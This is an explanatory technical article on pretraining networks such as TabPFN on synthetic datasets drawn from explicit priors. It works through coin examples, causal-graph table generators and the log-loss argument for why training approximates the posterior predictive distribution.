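# Pretraining on synthetic data from explicit priors as a way to control inductive bias

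## Inductive bias, priors and networks trained on simulated datasets

In pretraining on synthetic data from an explicit prior, a designer writes a program that generates random datasets, trains a neural network on millions of them, and only then applies the network to real data. The program acts as the prior does in Bayesian statistics, which treats learning as revising probabilities in light of evidence. The best-known product is TabPFN, a network that uses labelled rows of a table to predict the missing labels of other rows. The method is popular largely because it is fast and accurate on small datasets. A less common potential benefit is that the designer can influence which conclusion a model draws when the evidence leaves several open.

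### Why a learner needs a bias

Many different rules fit any finite set of observations, and those rules disagree about unobserved cases. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer some of these rules over others. The definition goes back to the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, who in 1980 described bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the training examples (quoted in *Deep Learning in Astrophysics*, 2025).

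*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) shows by counting that every learner needs an inductive bias. Suppose a function takes one of n inputs and returns one of k outputs, and a learner has seen its value at m of the inputs. Exactly k^(n−m) functions agree with what the learner has seen. At any unseen input, each of the k possible outputs is returned by exactly k^(n−m−1) of those functions, or 1/k of them, so the observations alone give no reason to prefer one output over another.

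Their worked example uses the numbers 0 to 18 as both inputs and outputs. A learner sees that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, and has to guess f(0). Most people would guess 0, because the function looks like f(x) = x. But x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11), taken as a remainder after division by 19, fits the three observations just as well and gives f(0) = 9. About 288 quintillion functions fit, and they split evenly over the nineteen possible answers. A Bayesian who starts by giving every function equal probability therefore still gives each answer probability 1/19 after seeing the data. Restricting the learner to a small class of functions doesn't help either, because the straight lines form a class of 361 functions, and so do the cubics with the same two leading terms as the one above.

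Experience with earlier problems cannot supply the missing preference from nothing, because the same counting argument applies to sequences of problems. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with a population of creatures, each randomly hard-wired to compute some function. A creature survives each day only if it produces the right output. After three days, all the survivors have been correct on the three inputs they have met, but on the fourth day they do no better than chance unless the starting population already favoured some functions. Ebtekar and colleagues propose favouring programs that are short relative to all the information one already has, although no computer can do this exactly.

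Some readers take results like these, known as no-free-lunch theorems, to mean that all learning algorithms are equally unjustified. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) traces that conclusion to treating an algorithm as a fixed function from data to conclusions, with its bias built in. Many algorithms instead take an explicitly stated model as a second input, and people can debate whether that model suits the case at hand. A prior written as a program is this kind of input, so people can dispute it before any real data are available.

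### Where the bias usually comes from

Ordinary neural networks get their biases from several places, and in none of them does the designer write down an assumption about the world.

One is the architecture, or how the network's parts connect and compute. In *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) took small language models and changed little besides the activation functions, the curves a network applies to its internal signals. They fitted flexible curves to one kind of text, froze them, and trained new models around them, more than 6,000 in total. Only 128 numbers carried over from the fitting stage. Curves fitted to the target data helped on all seven datasets, while curves fitted to mathematics questions made models worse than the standard design on English and on code. So 128 numbers can encode a substantial inductive bias.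 But an automatic search found these numbers, and it is still unclear which properties of the text they respond to.

The optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training, also affects inductive bias. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, trained a small network on three scrambled versions of a set of handwritten digits, one after another. The network forgot less of the earlier versions with an optimiser called Shampoo than with two more common optimisers, and its internal representation occupied fewer dimensions, even when the starting point was identical. The training corpus also contributes, because a model that learns to continue text predicts the kinds of things its training text contained.

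Most of these preferences are matters of degree. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, calls them soft inductive biases, meaning that the model can represent a very wide range of rules but favours the simpler ones that fit. The word "simpler" is less informative than it seems because, as Ebtekar and colleagues point out, any prior amounts to a preference for simplicity under some measure. Specifying that measure exactly therefore means specifying a prior.

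### Prior, posterior and prediction

A prior is a probability distribution over the processes that might have generated the data, held before seeing the data. The posterior is the same distribution after the data have reweighted it. For prediction, neither is the final product. What a Bayesian reports about a new case is the posterior predictive distribution, or PPD, which Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, write as an integral:

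p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, t) p(t | D) dt

Here D is the set of labelled examples, x is a new input, y is its unknown label, and t is one candidate process. The factor p(y | x, t) is the correct prediction if t is the true process, and p(t | D) is the posterior weight of t. By Bayes' rule, this weight is proportional to p(D | t) × p(t), the probability of the observed data under t multiplied by the prior weight of t. The integral averages the predictions of all the candidates using their posterior weights instead of selecting one, so the prediction stays spread out when several candidates remain plausible.

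### One coin and several priors

A coin lands heads with unknown probability θ, and each value of θ is one candidate process. The coin is tossed three times and lands heads each time. The problem is to predict how likely a fourth toss is to land heads.

A uniform prior gives every θ between 0 and 1 equal weight. A coin that lands heads with probability θ produces three heads in three tosses with probability θ³, so the posterior is proportional to θ³. The PPD for heads is the average of θ under that posterior, which is the integral of θ⁴ divided by the integral of θ³, or (1/5) ÷ (1/4) = 4/5. In general, the PPD for heads under this prior is (heads + 1) / (tosses + 2).

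Now suppose the prior allows only two equally likely coins, a fair one and one with heads on both sides. The two-headed coin produces three heads with certainty and the fair coin does so with probability 1/8, so after three heads the posterior probability is 8/9 for the two-headed coin and 1/9 for the fair one. The predicted probability of heads on the next toss is 8/9 × 1 + 1/9 × 1/2 = 17/18.

A third person might believe that nearly all coins are close to fair. This belief corresponds to the Beta(20,20) distribution, a bell-shaped curve over θ centred on one half. The predicted probability of heads is then the frequency of heads after adding twenty imaginary heads and twenty imaginary tails to the record, which is 23/43, or about 0.53.

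| Prior over the coin | Before any toss | After three heads | After three heads and a tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly fair | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Uniform over θ | 1/2 | 4/5 | 2/3 |
| Fair or two-headed, even odds | 3/4 | 17/18 | 1/2 |
| Beta(20,20) | 1/2 | 23/43 | 23/44 |

All the learners in the table reason correctly, and those in the same column have seen the same tosses, so their predictions differ only because of their priors. The top row is the coin version of the learner who never generalises. Giving equal probability to every possible sequence of tosses is mathematically the same as being certain that the coin is fair, so no run of heads changes the prediction. A learner with a uniform prior over θ, however, learns quickly, so a prior isn't neutral just because it is called "uniform". In the third row, one tail rules out the two-headed coin, and the prediction then stays at 1/2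 for good, even if the next thousand tosses are heads, because this prior gave no weight to a coin that merely favours heads.

### A network that does the averaging

The integral takes a line of algebra for coins, but it has no exact solution for most priors that anyone would want to use on real data. The standard approximations work by repeated sampling or optimisation, and Simeone and Romano (2025) note in *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* that this work has to start from scratch for each new dataset. Amortized inference, as *SelectPFN* (2026) defines it, replaces these separate computations with a network trained once on simulated data.

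A prior-data fitted network (PFN) is trained on datasets simulated from a prior. Each training step draws a process at random from the prior, uses it to generate a dataset, and hides some of the labels. The network predicts the hidden labels from the rest of the dataset, and its weights are adjusted to make the true labels more probable. The dataset is then discarded, and the procedure repeats with a new process, millions of times. On average, the training loss is lowest when the network outputs the posterior predictive distribution (PPD) of that prior. After training, the weights stay fixed. A user gives the network labelled examples from a real dataset as context, and it returns predictions for new cases in a single pass. Adapting to a new task from the context alone, without changing the weights, is called in-context learning.

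*Uncertainty Decomposition for Bayes-Filtered Transformers via Bayesian Predictive Inference* (2026) contains a nearly minimal example. At each training step, a program simulates sixteen coins, drawing each coin's probability of heads, θ, uniformly and tossing the coin 1,024 times. A two-layer network sees a random number of the first tosses and predicts later ones. The longer of two training runs covers 800,000 coins. The network receives no information about the order of the tosses. This is appropriate because order doesn't matter for a coin, but it means that the architecture supplies part of the inductive bias even in this simple case.

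Networks trained on different coin priors learn different rules. In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) trained one small transformer (the type of network behind current language models) on coins with θ equal to 0.2 or 0.8 at even odds, and another on coins with θ uniform between 0 and 1. They then gave both networks the same sequences from coins of 0.2 and 0.8. The first network should predict these better because it was trained only on those two coins, and its total error over 256 predictions was 2.293 bits lower than the second's. Exact Bayesian calculation with the two priors gives a difference of 2.290 bits, which matches the networks' result well within the sampling error of 0.015. Feder and Urbanke add that matching the Bayesian error does not prove that the network computes a posterior inside, a caveat that matters mainly to anyone hoping to find the prior in the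 network's workings.

Coins are also an easy case. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (2026) states that such a network would reproduce the PPD exactly if it had unlimited training data and were sufficiently expressive. No real network meets these conditions, so each one approximates the prior's predictions.

### Origins

Several lines of work led to the recipe. Neural processes, introduced in 2018, are networks that take a set of input–output pairs and predict the output at new inputs. They share much of their design with PFNs, but researchers usually trained them on fixed collections of real data. In simulation-based inference, a network is trained on the output of a simulator, such as one of a physical system, to recover the simulator's hidden parameters. A PFN instead predicts the next observation directly, and its prior usually covers far more than one simulator. Ortega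 and colleagues supplied the theoretical link to Bayes in 2019. They showed, as Grau-Moya and colleagues recount in *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), that a sequence predictor trained to completion on randomly drawn tasks behaves as a Bayes-optimal predictor for the distribution those tasks come from.

Müller and colleagues combined these ideas in 2021 and coined the name. Their main test used Gaussian processes, a standard family of random smooth functions whose exact PPD can be computed in the simplest case. The network's averages and confidence bands were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones. In a harder version with no exact solution, the network came closer to the right answer than two established methods and ran more than 200 times faster than the quicker of them. Its use on tables was still limited to datasets with thirty training examples.

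A year later, *TabPFN* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2022) raised that to 1,000 examples with up to 100 numerical columns. Its generator relied heavily on structural causal models, sets of equations in which each variable depends on its causes and some noise. Training took 20 hours on eight graphics cards and used about nine million synthetic datasets. On 18 benchmark tables, the network performed about as well in less than a second as the best automated model-selection systems did in an hour. A 2025 version handles up to 10,000 examples. Networks of this type are now called tabular foundation models, and *Mechanistic Evidence for Spectral Structures in Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2026) works with TabPFN 3.0 and competing models such as TabICLv2.

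Hollmann and colleagues considered PFNs a radical change in how learning algorithms are designed. In older methods, biases such as a limit on the depth of a decision tree had to be efficient to implement. With a PFN, the designer writes a generator whose datasets have the desired properties. Müller, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call this declarative programming. To get an algorithm that handles missing values or asymmetric noise, the designer includes them in the simulated data. This accurately describes what the network is trained on, but experiments are needed to show how closely its predictions reflect the intended bias.

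### Web pretraining, where nobody wrote the prior

Large language models come from web pretraining, which means training on huge collections of human-written text and other found data. Like a PFN, a language model learns to predict the next item across a vast number of different sources, and it adapts to its context with frozen weights. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) therefore treat frontier models as implicitly trained on samples from an unknown distribution of data generators. On this view, such a model has something like a prior, but the prior is implicit in the corpus and the architecture, and its contents can be learned only by measuring it. Feder and Urbanke note that the analogy is limited, because if the training data are not fresh draws from a stable class of sources, there is no well-defined Bayesian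 predictor for the model to imitate.

*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) measured the priors of open language models about coin flips, using the probabilities they gave for the next word after fifty variants of a prompt such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on". Every model favoured heads. Models without instruction training still gave heads a probability of roughly 60 to 80 per cent when the prompt stated a different bias. Nobody chose this preference, and it may only reflect how often people write "heads" after those words. If so, it would be a sensible prior for predicting text, but a poor one for predicting coin flips.

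Gupta and colleagues found that adding example tosses to the prompt shifted the models' estimates roughly as Bayesian updating would, but with somewhat more weight on recent tosses. They attributed most of the remaining error to bad priors rather than bad updating. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) instead attributed the error to updating. It compared seven open models with the rule (heads + 1) / (tosses + 2) over 100 tosses. Smaller models' estimates stayed too close to one half, while larger models' estimates often moved too far towards 0 or 1. Both studies used models from 2024 or earlier, so these errors may not carry over to current systems.

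Without knowing a model's prior, an observer who sees a surprising prediction has trouble telling an unusual assumption from faulty inference. The rule in *BayesBench*, for example, is correct only for a uniform prior. A model whose prior contained only coins with a 0.05 or 0.95 probability of heads would quickly make extreme predictions while updating perfectly. With a PFN, the prior is written down, so one can compute or approximate the predictions it implies and compare them with the network's.

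This is the appeal of explicit priors, and it raises three questions for the evidence. The first is whether the biases are easier to understand. Müller and colleagues counted interpretability among the advantages of Bayesian prediction, since the prior describes what the model expects. But even a prior written as a readable program may have implications for a particular table that its author never foresaw. The 2025 position paper by Müller and colleagues also lists as a shortcoming that users cannot see which process a PFN has inferred.

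If pretraining on synthetic data makes inductive biases more controllable, changing one assumption in the generator should change the trained network in that respect and not in others. However, the architecture and optimiser have their own biases, which can still affect the network where training has not fully imposed the prior.

A PFN's forecast of 80 per cent is the probability that follows from a stated prior and the data in the context. Whether events forecast at 80 per cent happen four times in five depends on how well the prior matches the world. Simeone and Romano state the same condition for Bayesian measures of what a model does not know, which are meaningful only if the prior and the likelihood are well specified.

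## Writing the prior as a program that generates datasets

The coin priors above each fit on one line, but a prior over tables has to cover how many columns a table has, which of them influence each other, how strongly, and with how much noise. Designers write a program that makes these choices at random and then generates a table. Hollmann and colleagues required only that their program be efficient to sample from. There is no need to calculate the probability of a particular table, and for most such programs it can't be done. This allows very rich priors, but it also means designers have to study them mainly through samples.

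### From a random graph to a table

Most tabular priors are built on structural causal models (SCMs). An SCM consists of a directed acyclic graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop, and one equation per node:

z_i = f_i(parents of z_i, e_i)

Here z_i is the value at node i, its parents are the nodes with arrows into it, f_i is a function, and e_i is random noise. The graph and the functions stay fixed for a whole table, but the program draws new noise for each row. Because the graph has no loops, the program can compute each node after its parents.

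Take a model with three nodes. The program has drawn a graph in which a influences b, and both influence the label:

a = e1

b = tanh(2a) + 0.1·e2

label = 1 if b + 0.5a is positive, otherwise 0

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1, and e1 and e2 are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Suppose the first row has e1 = 0.5 and e2 = −1. Then a = 0.5, and b = tanh(1) − 0.1, or about 0.66. The sum b + 0.5a is about 0.91, so the label is 1. Two more draws of the noise give two more rows:

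| e1 | e2 | a | b | b + 0.5a | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.91 | 1 |
| −0.3 | 0.5 | −0.30 | −0.49 | −0.64 | 0 |
| 0.02 | −1 | 0.02 | −0.06 | −0.05 | 0 |

The network receives only the labels and the nodes the program picked as features, not the noise columns. If a and b are both features, they determine the label exactly. If the program hides b, the label in the third row becomes uncertain. A row with a = 0.02 gets label 1 whenever 0.1·e2 is above −0.05, which happens about 69 per cent of the time. So the choice of visible nodes also determines how much uncertainty would remain even with unlimited data. The program could also pick a as the target, and the network would then have to predict a cause from its effect.

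The 2022 TabPFN generator follows the same procedure on a larger scale. For each dataset, it takes these steps:

1. Draw a number of layers and a width, and lay out the nodes like the units of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain neural network in which each layer feeds the next.
2. Draw a weight for every arrow, then delete a random share of the arrows.
3. Pick some nodes at random as features and one as the target.
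4. Draw a noise distribution for each node, and one of four activation functions for the whole dataset.
5. For each of 1,024 rows, draw the noise, pass it through the graph, and record the values at the chosen nodes.

Each node adds up its weighted parents and its noise, then applies the activation function. Half of the datasets come from a simpler generator, which passes random inputs through one random network and uses the output as the target.

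At this point, the target is still a number. To turn it into classes, the program draws the number of classes, picks random target values as cut points, and labels each row by the interval its target falls in. It then shuffles the labels so that their order carries no information. The same binning turns some features into categories. The 2022 program generates no missing values, and TabPFN fills gaps in real tables with zeros. Later designs include missing values in the prior. Neuralk-AI's *Seldon TFM family* (2026) describes a generator that deletes cells from half of its training tables, often across several columns at once.

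### What each choice assumes

The type of equation determines whether relationships are smooth or stepped. Replacing tanh(2a) in the example with "0.8 if a is above 0.1, otherwise −0.8" makes b jump at a threshold instead of rising gradually. MLP equations mostly give gradual changes, while equations made from decision trees give flat regions with sudden jumps, each at a threshold in a single column. If a benefit starts at age 65, for example, a Bayesian whose prior contains only smooth equations would expect people aged 64 and 66 to have similar outcomes, and would need many rows near the threshold to conclude otherwise.

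The prior favors small graphs because Hollmann and colleagues define simplicity as having few nodes and parameters. Their program draws a typical layer width between 5 and 130 on a logarithmic scale, so half of the draws fall below about 25, compared with about 67 on an ordinary scale. This is only one measure of simplicity. The rule for checking whether eight binary columns contain an odd number of ones can be stated in one line, but it counts as complicated under this prior because small random networks rarely compute it.

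The designer specifies a range for the noise instead of a single value. In TabPFN's generator, the typical standard deviation of the noise lies between 0.0001 and 0.3, again on a logarithmic scale, and the network has to infer from each table how noisy it is. Generators also differ in where the noise comes from. *TabICLv2* (Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) adds no noise at the nodes. Each node holds several numbers, only some of which reach the table, and the rest act as noise, as the hidden b did. *Xiaomi-TabLDM* (2026) uses the same kind of random graph but also injects Gaussian noise.

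Table sizes are part of the prior too. TabPFN was trained on up to 100 features and on contexts of any length up to about a thousand rows. TabICLv2 was trained first on tables of 1,024 rows and finally on tables of up to 60,000, and its stated settings imply that its contexts always held at least about 300 labelled rows. The ratio of rows to features also matters. In *Towards Evaluating Data Priors for Tabular Foundation Models*, Türkmen, Kaya and colleagues (2026) varied the shape of the training tables and got the best predictions from 500 rows and ten features, the shape closest to their test tables.

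Filtering is the easiest of these assumptions to miss, because it does not appear in the code for graphs and equations. The TabICLv2 program discards a table if a simple tree model cannot predict its target better than a constant guess, and it rejects graphs in which the features and the target share no ancestor. These filters removed roughly 35 per cent of classification tables and 25 per cent of regression tables in the first stage of training. Qu and colleagues added them because training converges better without such tables. But the prior the network learns is the distribution of tables that pass the filters. A Bayesian with that prior begins nearly certain that the features have some predictive value, which is the wrong starting point for a real table of pure noise.

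### TabPFN, TabICLv2 and O'PRIOR

The three generators share the causal-graph core and differ in which aspects of real tables they try to imitate.

| | TabPFN (2022) | TabICLv2 | O'PRIOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph | Layered network with arrows deleted | 2 to 32 nodes, very uneven connectivity | Several kinds of mechanism joined in one graph |
| Equations | Weighted sums with one activation function per dataset | Eight function types, smooth and stepped | MLPs, trees, convolutions, Gaussian processes, time-lagged equations |
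| Noise | Drawn at each node | Unobserved parts of each node | Noise in the mechanisms, plus measurement errors, outliers and wrong labels |
| Missing values | None | None | Three mechanisms |
| Context and query rows | Same process | Same process | May differ |

TabICLv2's program is designed to generate varied datasets. It places an arrow from node i to a later node j with probability sigmoid(A + B_i + C_j), where the sigmoid turns any number into a probability. A sets how dense the whole graph is, B_i how many arrows leave node i, and C_j how many enter node j. All three come from a Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme values fairly often, so occasionally one node influences nearly every later node. Qu and colleagues noticed that in some real tables many categorical columns have the same number of categories. Independent draws would rarely reproduce this, so the program first draws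 a shared tendency for the table and then draws each column's number of categories around it.

The two teams also used real data differently. Hollmann and colleagues set their ranges partly from properties of 150 real datasets, such as class balance and the strength of correlations between features, and tested candidate models on the same datasets. Their choices therefore put some information from real tables into the prior. Qu and colleagues developed their prior mostly without experimental feedback, because testing every detail would have been impractical and would have risked tailoring the prior to the validation data. They could not compare it with the prior of the 2025 version of TabPFN, because that prior's code is not public. Outside auditors therefore cannot inspect that prior, even though it is explicit to the company that owns it.

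*Shaping the Prior* (Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues, 2026) argues that standard generators produce tables that are too well-behaved. Its generator, O'PRIOR, creates a table from a structural causal model (SCM), which can combine several types of equation in one graph, and then damages the table in controlled ways.

One module deletes cells by three mechanisms. In a table of incomes, cells might go missing at random, or more often for younger people, or more often for high earners. The third case is the hardest because whether a value is missing depends on the value itself. Another module adds confounding, in which a hidden cause affects both a feature and the target. It draws a number for each row and adds a multiple of it to some features and to the target, so they move together although neither causes the other.

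A further module creates shortcuts, columns that predict the label well in the context and badly in the rows to be predicted. With y as the standardised label, the program sets such a column to

x = λ·y + noise in context rows

x = s·ρ·λ·y + noise in query rows

where ρ is at most 1 and weakens the link, and s is either 1 or −1 and can reverse it. With λ = 2, ρ = 0.5 and s = −1, a row with y = 1 has a value near 2 in the context and near −1 among the query rows.

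As a simplified case, suppose that of all the columns that match a binary label perfectly in the context, four in five are genuine and one in five is a shortcut that reverses half the time. On a query row, such a column predicts the label correctly with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. If the column is the only evidence, a Bayesian with this prior stays at 90 per cent confidence however many context rows there are. The Bayesian is just as cautious when the column is genuine, because the context alone cannot distinguish the two kinds. The frequency of shortcuts in the generator therefore determines how much accuracy the designer gives up on genuine columns in return for protection against shortcuts.

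O'PRIOR can also make its tables harder during training by gradually shifting from a mild set of ranges to a harsh one. The training data then doesn't come from a single fixed distribution, so it is less clear which prior the final network should match.

Newer generators have made similar changes. The program behind *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) generates columns with very many categories. It also generates tables whose test rows come from a different group than the training rows, as when a model has to make predictions for a hospital that contributed no labelled patients.

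### Building a prior for one field

A general table generator leaves out structure that specialists consider essential. Survival analysis, for example, predicts the time until an event such as death or machine failure. Many of its records are censored, meaning that the study ended or the patient left before the event, so the record gives only a time up to which the event had not happened.

Seletkov, Hager and colleagues (2026), in *Survival In-Context*, start with an ordinary SCM. It generates each patient's features and, in place of a label, two risk scores, r1 and r2. A formula then turns the scores into an event time:

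T = e^(−r1) · H⁻¹( e^(r1−r2) · (−log U) )

U is a random number between 0 and 1. H(t) is the risk that a patient with both scores at zero accumulates by time t, and H⁻¹ is its inverse. If H(t) = t², so H⁻¹ is the square root, and U = 0.5, that patient has the event at time 0.83. Raising only r2 to 1 multiplies the risk at every moment by e, about 2.7, and brings the event forward to 0.50. Raising both scores to 1 makes risk accumulate as if time passed e times as fast, and brings the event forward to 0.31. These two effects match the assumptions of two classical families of survival model, and the formula covers both families and the cases between them.

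The program then adds censoring. If the study ends at time 0.4, the table records the first two patients as event-free at 0.4, and only the third as having had the event. Patients may also drop out at rates that depend on their features, but Seletkov and colleagues ruled out any hidden cause that affects both dropping out and the event. This keeps the problem solvable, but it is a strong assumption about medicine. The prior excludes trials in which the sickest patients leave for reasons the table does not record.

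The formula uses a few standard shapes for H, so a second generator draws survival curves from random networks whose output can only increase with time. This gives shapes that no standard formula has.

The same approach works for graph data, such as papers linked by citations, where the task is to label each paper. *Learning Posterior Predictive Distributions for Node Classification from Synthetic Graph Priors* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) generates features and labels with an SCM, then links nodes based on their labels. The main parameter is the link rate within a class divided by the sum of the rates within and between classes. It ranges from 0.1 to 0.9, so the prior includes both graphs where neighbours usually have different labels and graphs where they usually share one. In some training graphs the links don't depend on the labels, so the model has to learn that links can be useless.

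### Inspecting samples before training

Since the prior is a program, the designer can run it and look at the output before any training. Statisticians call this a prior predictive check, and *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) recommends it for understanding what a set of priors implies.

Gabry, Simpson and colleagues (2017), in *Visualization in Bayesian workflow*, show why priors need to be checked by simulating data from them. They wanted to estimate ground-level air pollution from satellite readings, with a separate straight line for each region of the world. When they gave the slopes and intercepts the very wide "vague" priors that textbooks sometimes recommend, the simulated pollution levels were physically impossible. The model works with logarithms, so an intercept of 10, which is unremarkable under such a prior, multiplies the predicted pollution by more than 20,000. Gabry and colleagues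 attribute the failure mainly to leaving existing knowledge of the problem out of the priors. When they centred the priors on the assumption that the satellite is roughly right, the simulations became far more plausible, although some still exceeded 22,000 micrograms per cubic metre, which is extremely high. They recommend judging a prior as a whole rather than one parameter at a time, and leafing through a "flip book" of simulated datasets. A good prior should sometimes produce extreme but believable data, and never absurd data.

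Seletkov and colleagues did something close to this when they plotted 512 generated datasets and checked that the survival curves varied in shape and the datasets varied in difficulty. Looking at samples is less useful for a general table generator, because almost any table could plausibly be real data, so researchers compare summary statistics instead. Bouadi and colleagues drew 50 tables at a time from O'PRIOR and from TabICLv2's generator and compared them with four real datasets. The gaps between the two priors were small, and which one came closer to the real data depended on the statistic. O'PRIOR was closer on the correlations between columns (0.745 against 0.710 on a diabetes dataset, where 1 is a perfect match), while TabICLv2 was closer on the spread of values within columns (0.988 against 0.974).

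Averages can also hide gaps in coverage. *From Synthetic Priors to Model Behavior* (2026) describes synthetic and real tables by the same structural measures and checks whether each real table has synthetic ones nearby. This is more useful than an average to someone analysing one particular table. But resemblance to real data is an imperfect target, since Türkmen and colleagues found that one of the priors least like real tables still trained a competitive model.

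### Why readable code can define an obscure prior

A program that draws a random network favors some functions over others, even if its designer considers the choice neutral. *Neural Redshift* (2024) shows that networks with random weights tend to compute functions of a particular complexity, which depends on the architecture. Changing the activation function in a generator can therefore change how wiggly the typical relationship is, although no line of the program sets this explicitly.

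Hollmann and colleagues ran into a similar unintended effect. In real tables, some features matter much more than others. In a wide random network, each feature acts through many random weights whose effects average out, so all features end up about equally important. To correct this, they drew an importance for each feature and scaled its outgoing weights accordingly.

Such regularities can reveal the causal graph. Suppose x1 is pure noise, x2 is x1 plus new noise, and x3 is x2 plus new noise. If each noise term has variance 1, the three variables have variances 1, 2 and 3, so sorting the columns by variance recovers the causal order. *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (2021) found this pattern across commonly simulated causal models and traced it to the ranges that researchers choose for weights and noise. A network trained on such tables could learn to infer causal order from scale, a rule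 that fails when a column's units change from metres to millimetres. The TabPFN and TabICLv2 programs remove this particular clue by rescaling every column to the same variance.

A prior's name is a poor guide to the tables it generates. Türkmen and colleagues summarised the tables from eleven priors and found that priors from the same code library resembled each other more than priors built on the same mechanism in different libraries. Two generators both called "MLP prior" can differ considerably, because routine code for selecting columns, scaling values and forming classes also shapes the tables.

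Finally, mistakes in the program become part of the prior, because the network trains on the tables that the code actually produces. Qu and colleagues report two in the generator for TabICLv2. They meant the types of function within a table to be correlated, so that some tables would use mostly one type, but a bug switched this off. They also meant to warp the numbers that go into the table, but the code instead warps the values passed to later nodes in the graph.

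## Training a network to predict as the prior implies

Training uses the generator only to produce datasets, without calculating a posterior. A standard loss function is enough to push the network's outputs towards the posterior predictive distribution (PPD) implied by the prior.

### The training loop

Later models have changed little in the training loop that Müller and colleagues introduced in 2021. In full, one step runs as follows:

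1. Draw a process t from the prior.
2. Use t to generate N labelled examples.
3. Draw a number n at random. The first n examples become the context D, and the other N − n become queries.
4. Give the network D and the inputs of the queries, but not their labels. For each query x, the network returns a probability distribution q(y | x, D) over the possible labels.
5. Compute the log loss, which is −log q for the true label, added up over the queries. A true label that had probability 0.9 costs 0.11, and one that had probability 0.01 costs 4.6.
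6. Adjust the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and discard the dataset.

In practice, each step processes a batch of datasets (64 for TabICLv2) and averages their losses.

Drawing the context size n at random trains the network to predict from both small and large datasets. If every n were equally likely, small contexts would dominate the training because they leave more queries. With N = 100, an empty context leaves 100 queries, while a context of 99 leaves one. Müller and colleagues drew each n with probability proportional to 1/(N − n), so that every context size contributes about the same number of predictions.

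Because every step uses new simulated data, the network cannot lower its loss by memorising examples. Müller and colleagues note that an improvement in training loss always brings the network closer to the exact PPD, so they could choose settings such as the learning rate without a separate validation set. The network can still predict poorly if the prior is bad.

### Why the log loss leads to the PPD

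Suppose a program draws θ for a million coins from the uniform prior and tosses each coin four times. About 250,000 of the coins start with three heads, and about 200,000 of those land heads again. The 250,000 coins have different values of θ, but the network receives the same context for all of them, so it has to make the same prediction for each. The prediction that fits them best is 200,000/250,000, or 4/5, which is the PPD. The posterior weighting happens automatically, because coins that rarely produce three heads are rare among the 250,000.

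The log loss makes 4/5 the best answer. If the network gives heads a probability of q, its average loss on these coins is

−0.8 log q − 0.2 log(1 − q)

With natural logarithms, the expected log loss is 0.592 at q = 0.6, 0.500 at q = 0.8 and 0.640 at q = 0.95. The forecast of 0.95 is closer to 0.8 than 0.6 is, but its expected loss is higher because log loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

The general argument has the same form. The expected loss over everything the generator can produce is

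L = E[ −log q(y | x, D) ]

Consider all the simulated datasets that share a particular context D and query x. Their labels follow the PPD, p(y | x, D), so

L = E[ Σ p(y | x, D) × (−log q(y | x, D)) ]

where the sum runs over the possible labels and the average over D and x. Replacing −log q with −log p + log(p/q) splits the loss into two parts:

L = E[ Σ −p log p ] + E[ Σ p log(p/q) ]

The first part is the loss that the exact PPD would incur. It depends on the prior but not on the network's weights, so it is constant during training. The second part is the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the PPD to the network's output. The KL divergence is the average extra log loss from predicting with q when the labels follow p. It is zero if p and q are identical and positive otherwise. In the coin example, the constant is 0.500, and the KL divergence is 0.092 for the forecast of 0.6 and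 0.140 for the forecast of 0.95. Training can reduce only the KL part, which reaches its minimum when q equals the PPD.

Müller and colleagues proved that if some setting of the weights reproduces the PPD exactly, then the setting with the lowest loss does so for every dataset the prior can generate. A real network may lack the capacity to reproduce the PPD exactly, and even if it has that capacity, gradient descent may stop at weights with a higher loss.

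The loss is also an average over the prior. If one kind of table makes up a millionth of the draws, a KL divergence of 1 on those tables raises the loss by only 0.000001, so training does little to correct it. The argument gives no guarantee for tables that the prior never generates.

For most priors nobody knows the constant, so we can't tell from the loss alone how close a network is to the PPD. A loss of 0.5 is perfect for the coins above but could be poor for another prior. The constant cancels when we subtract the losses of two methods on the same simulated data, so the method with the lower loss is closer to the PPD on average. Müller and colleagues relied on this comparison in their experiments.

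### How the network reads a table

A transformer represents its input as a list of vectors, or tokens. It repeatedly updates each token with a weighted average of information from other tokens, an operation called attention. The weights depend on how well the tokens' contents match.

In the 2021 design, each labelled example is one token, the sum of an encoding of its input and an encoding of its label. A query token encodes only its input. Müller and colleagues left out the markers that language models use to show each token's position in the text, so reordering the examples does not change the network's predictions.

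Context tokens attend to one another. Each query attends to the context but not to other queries, because the prediction for one patient should not depend on which other patients are in the same batch. *TabFM* (Kong, Louidor Ilan and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual mechanism. The network adds minus infinity to the matching score of every query row before turning scores into weights, so those rows get zero weight.

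Because of this separation, the network returns a distribution for each query on its own, not a joint distribution over several queries. Before any toss, the uniform coin prior gives each of the next two tosses a probability of 1/2 of landing heads. The probability that both land heads is 1/3, not the product 1/4, because a first head makes a second more likely. To get 1/3 from the network, a user has to add an imagined first head to the context, query again, and multiply the two predictions, which gives 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3.

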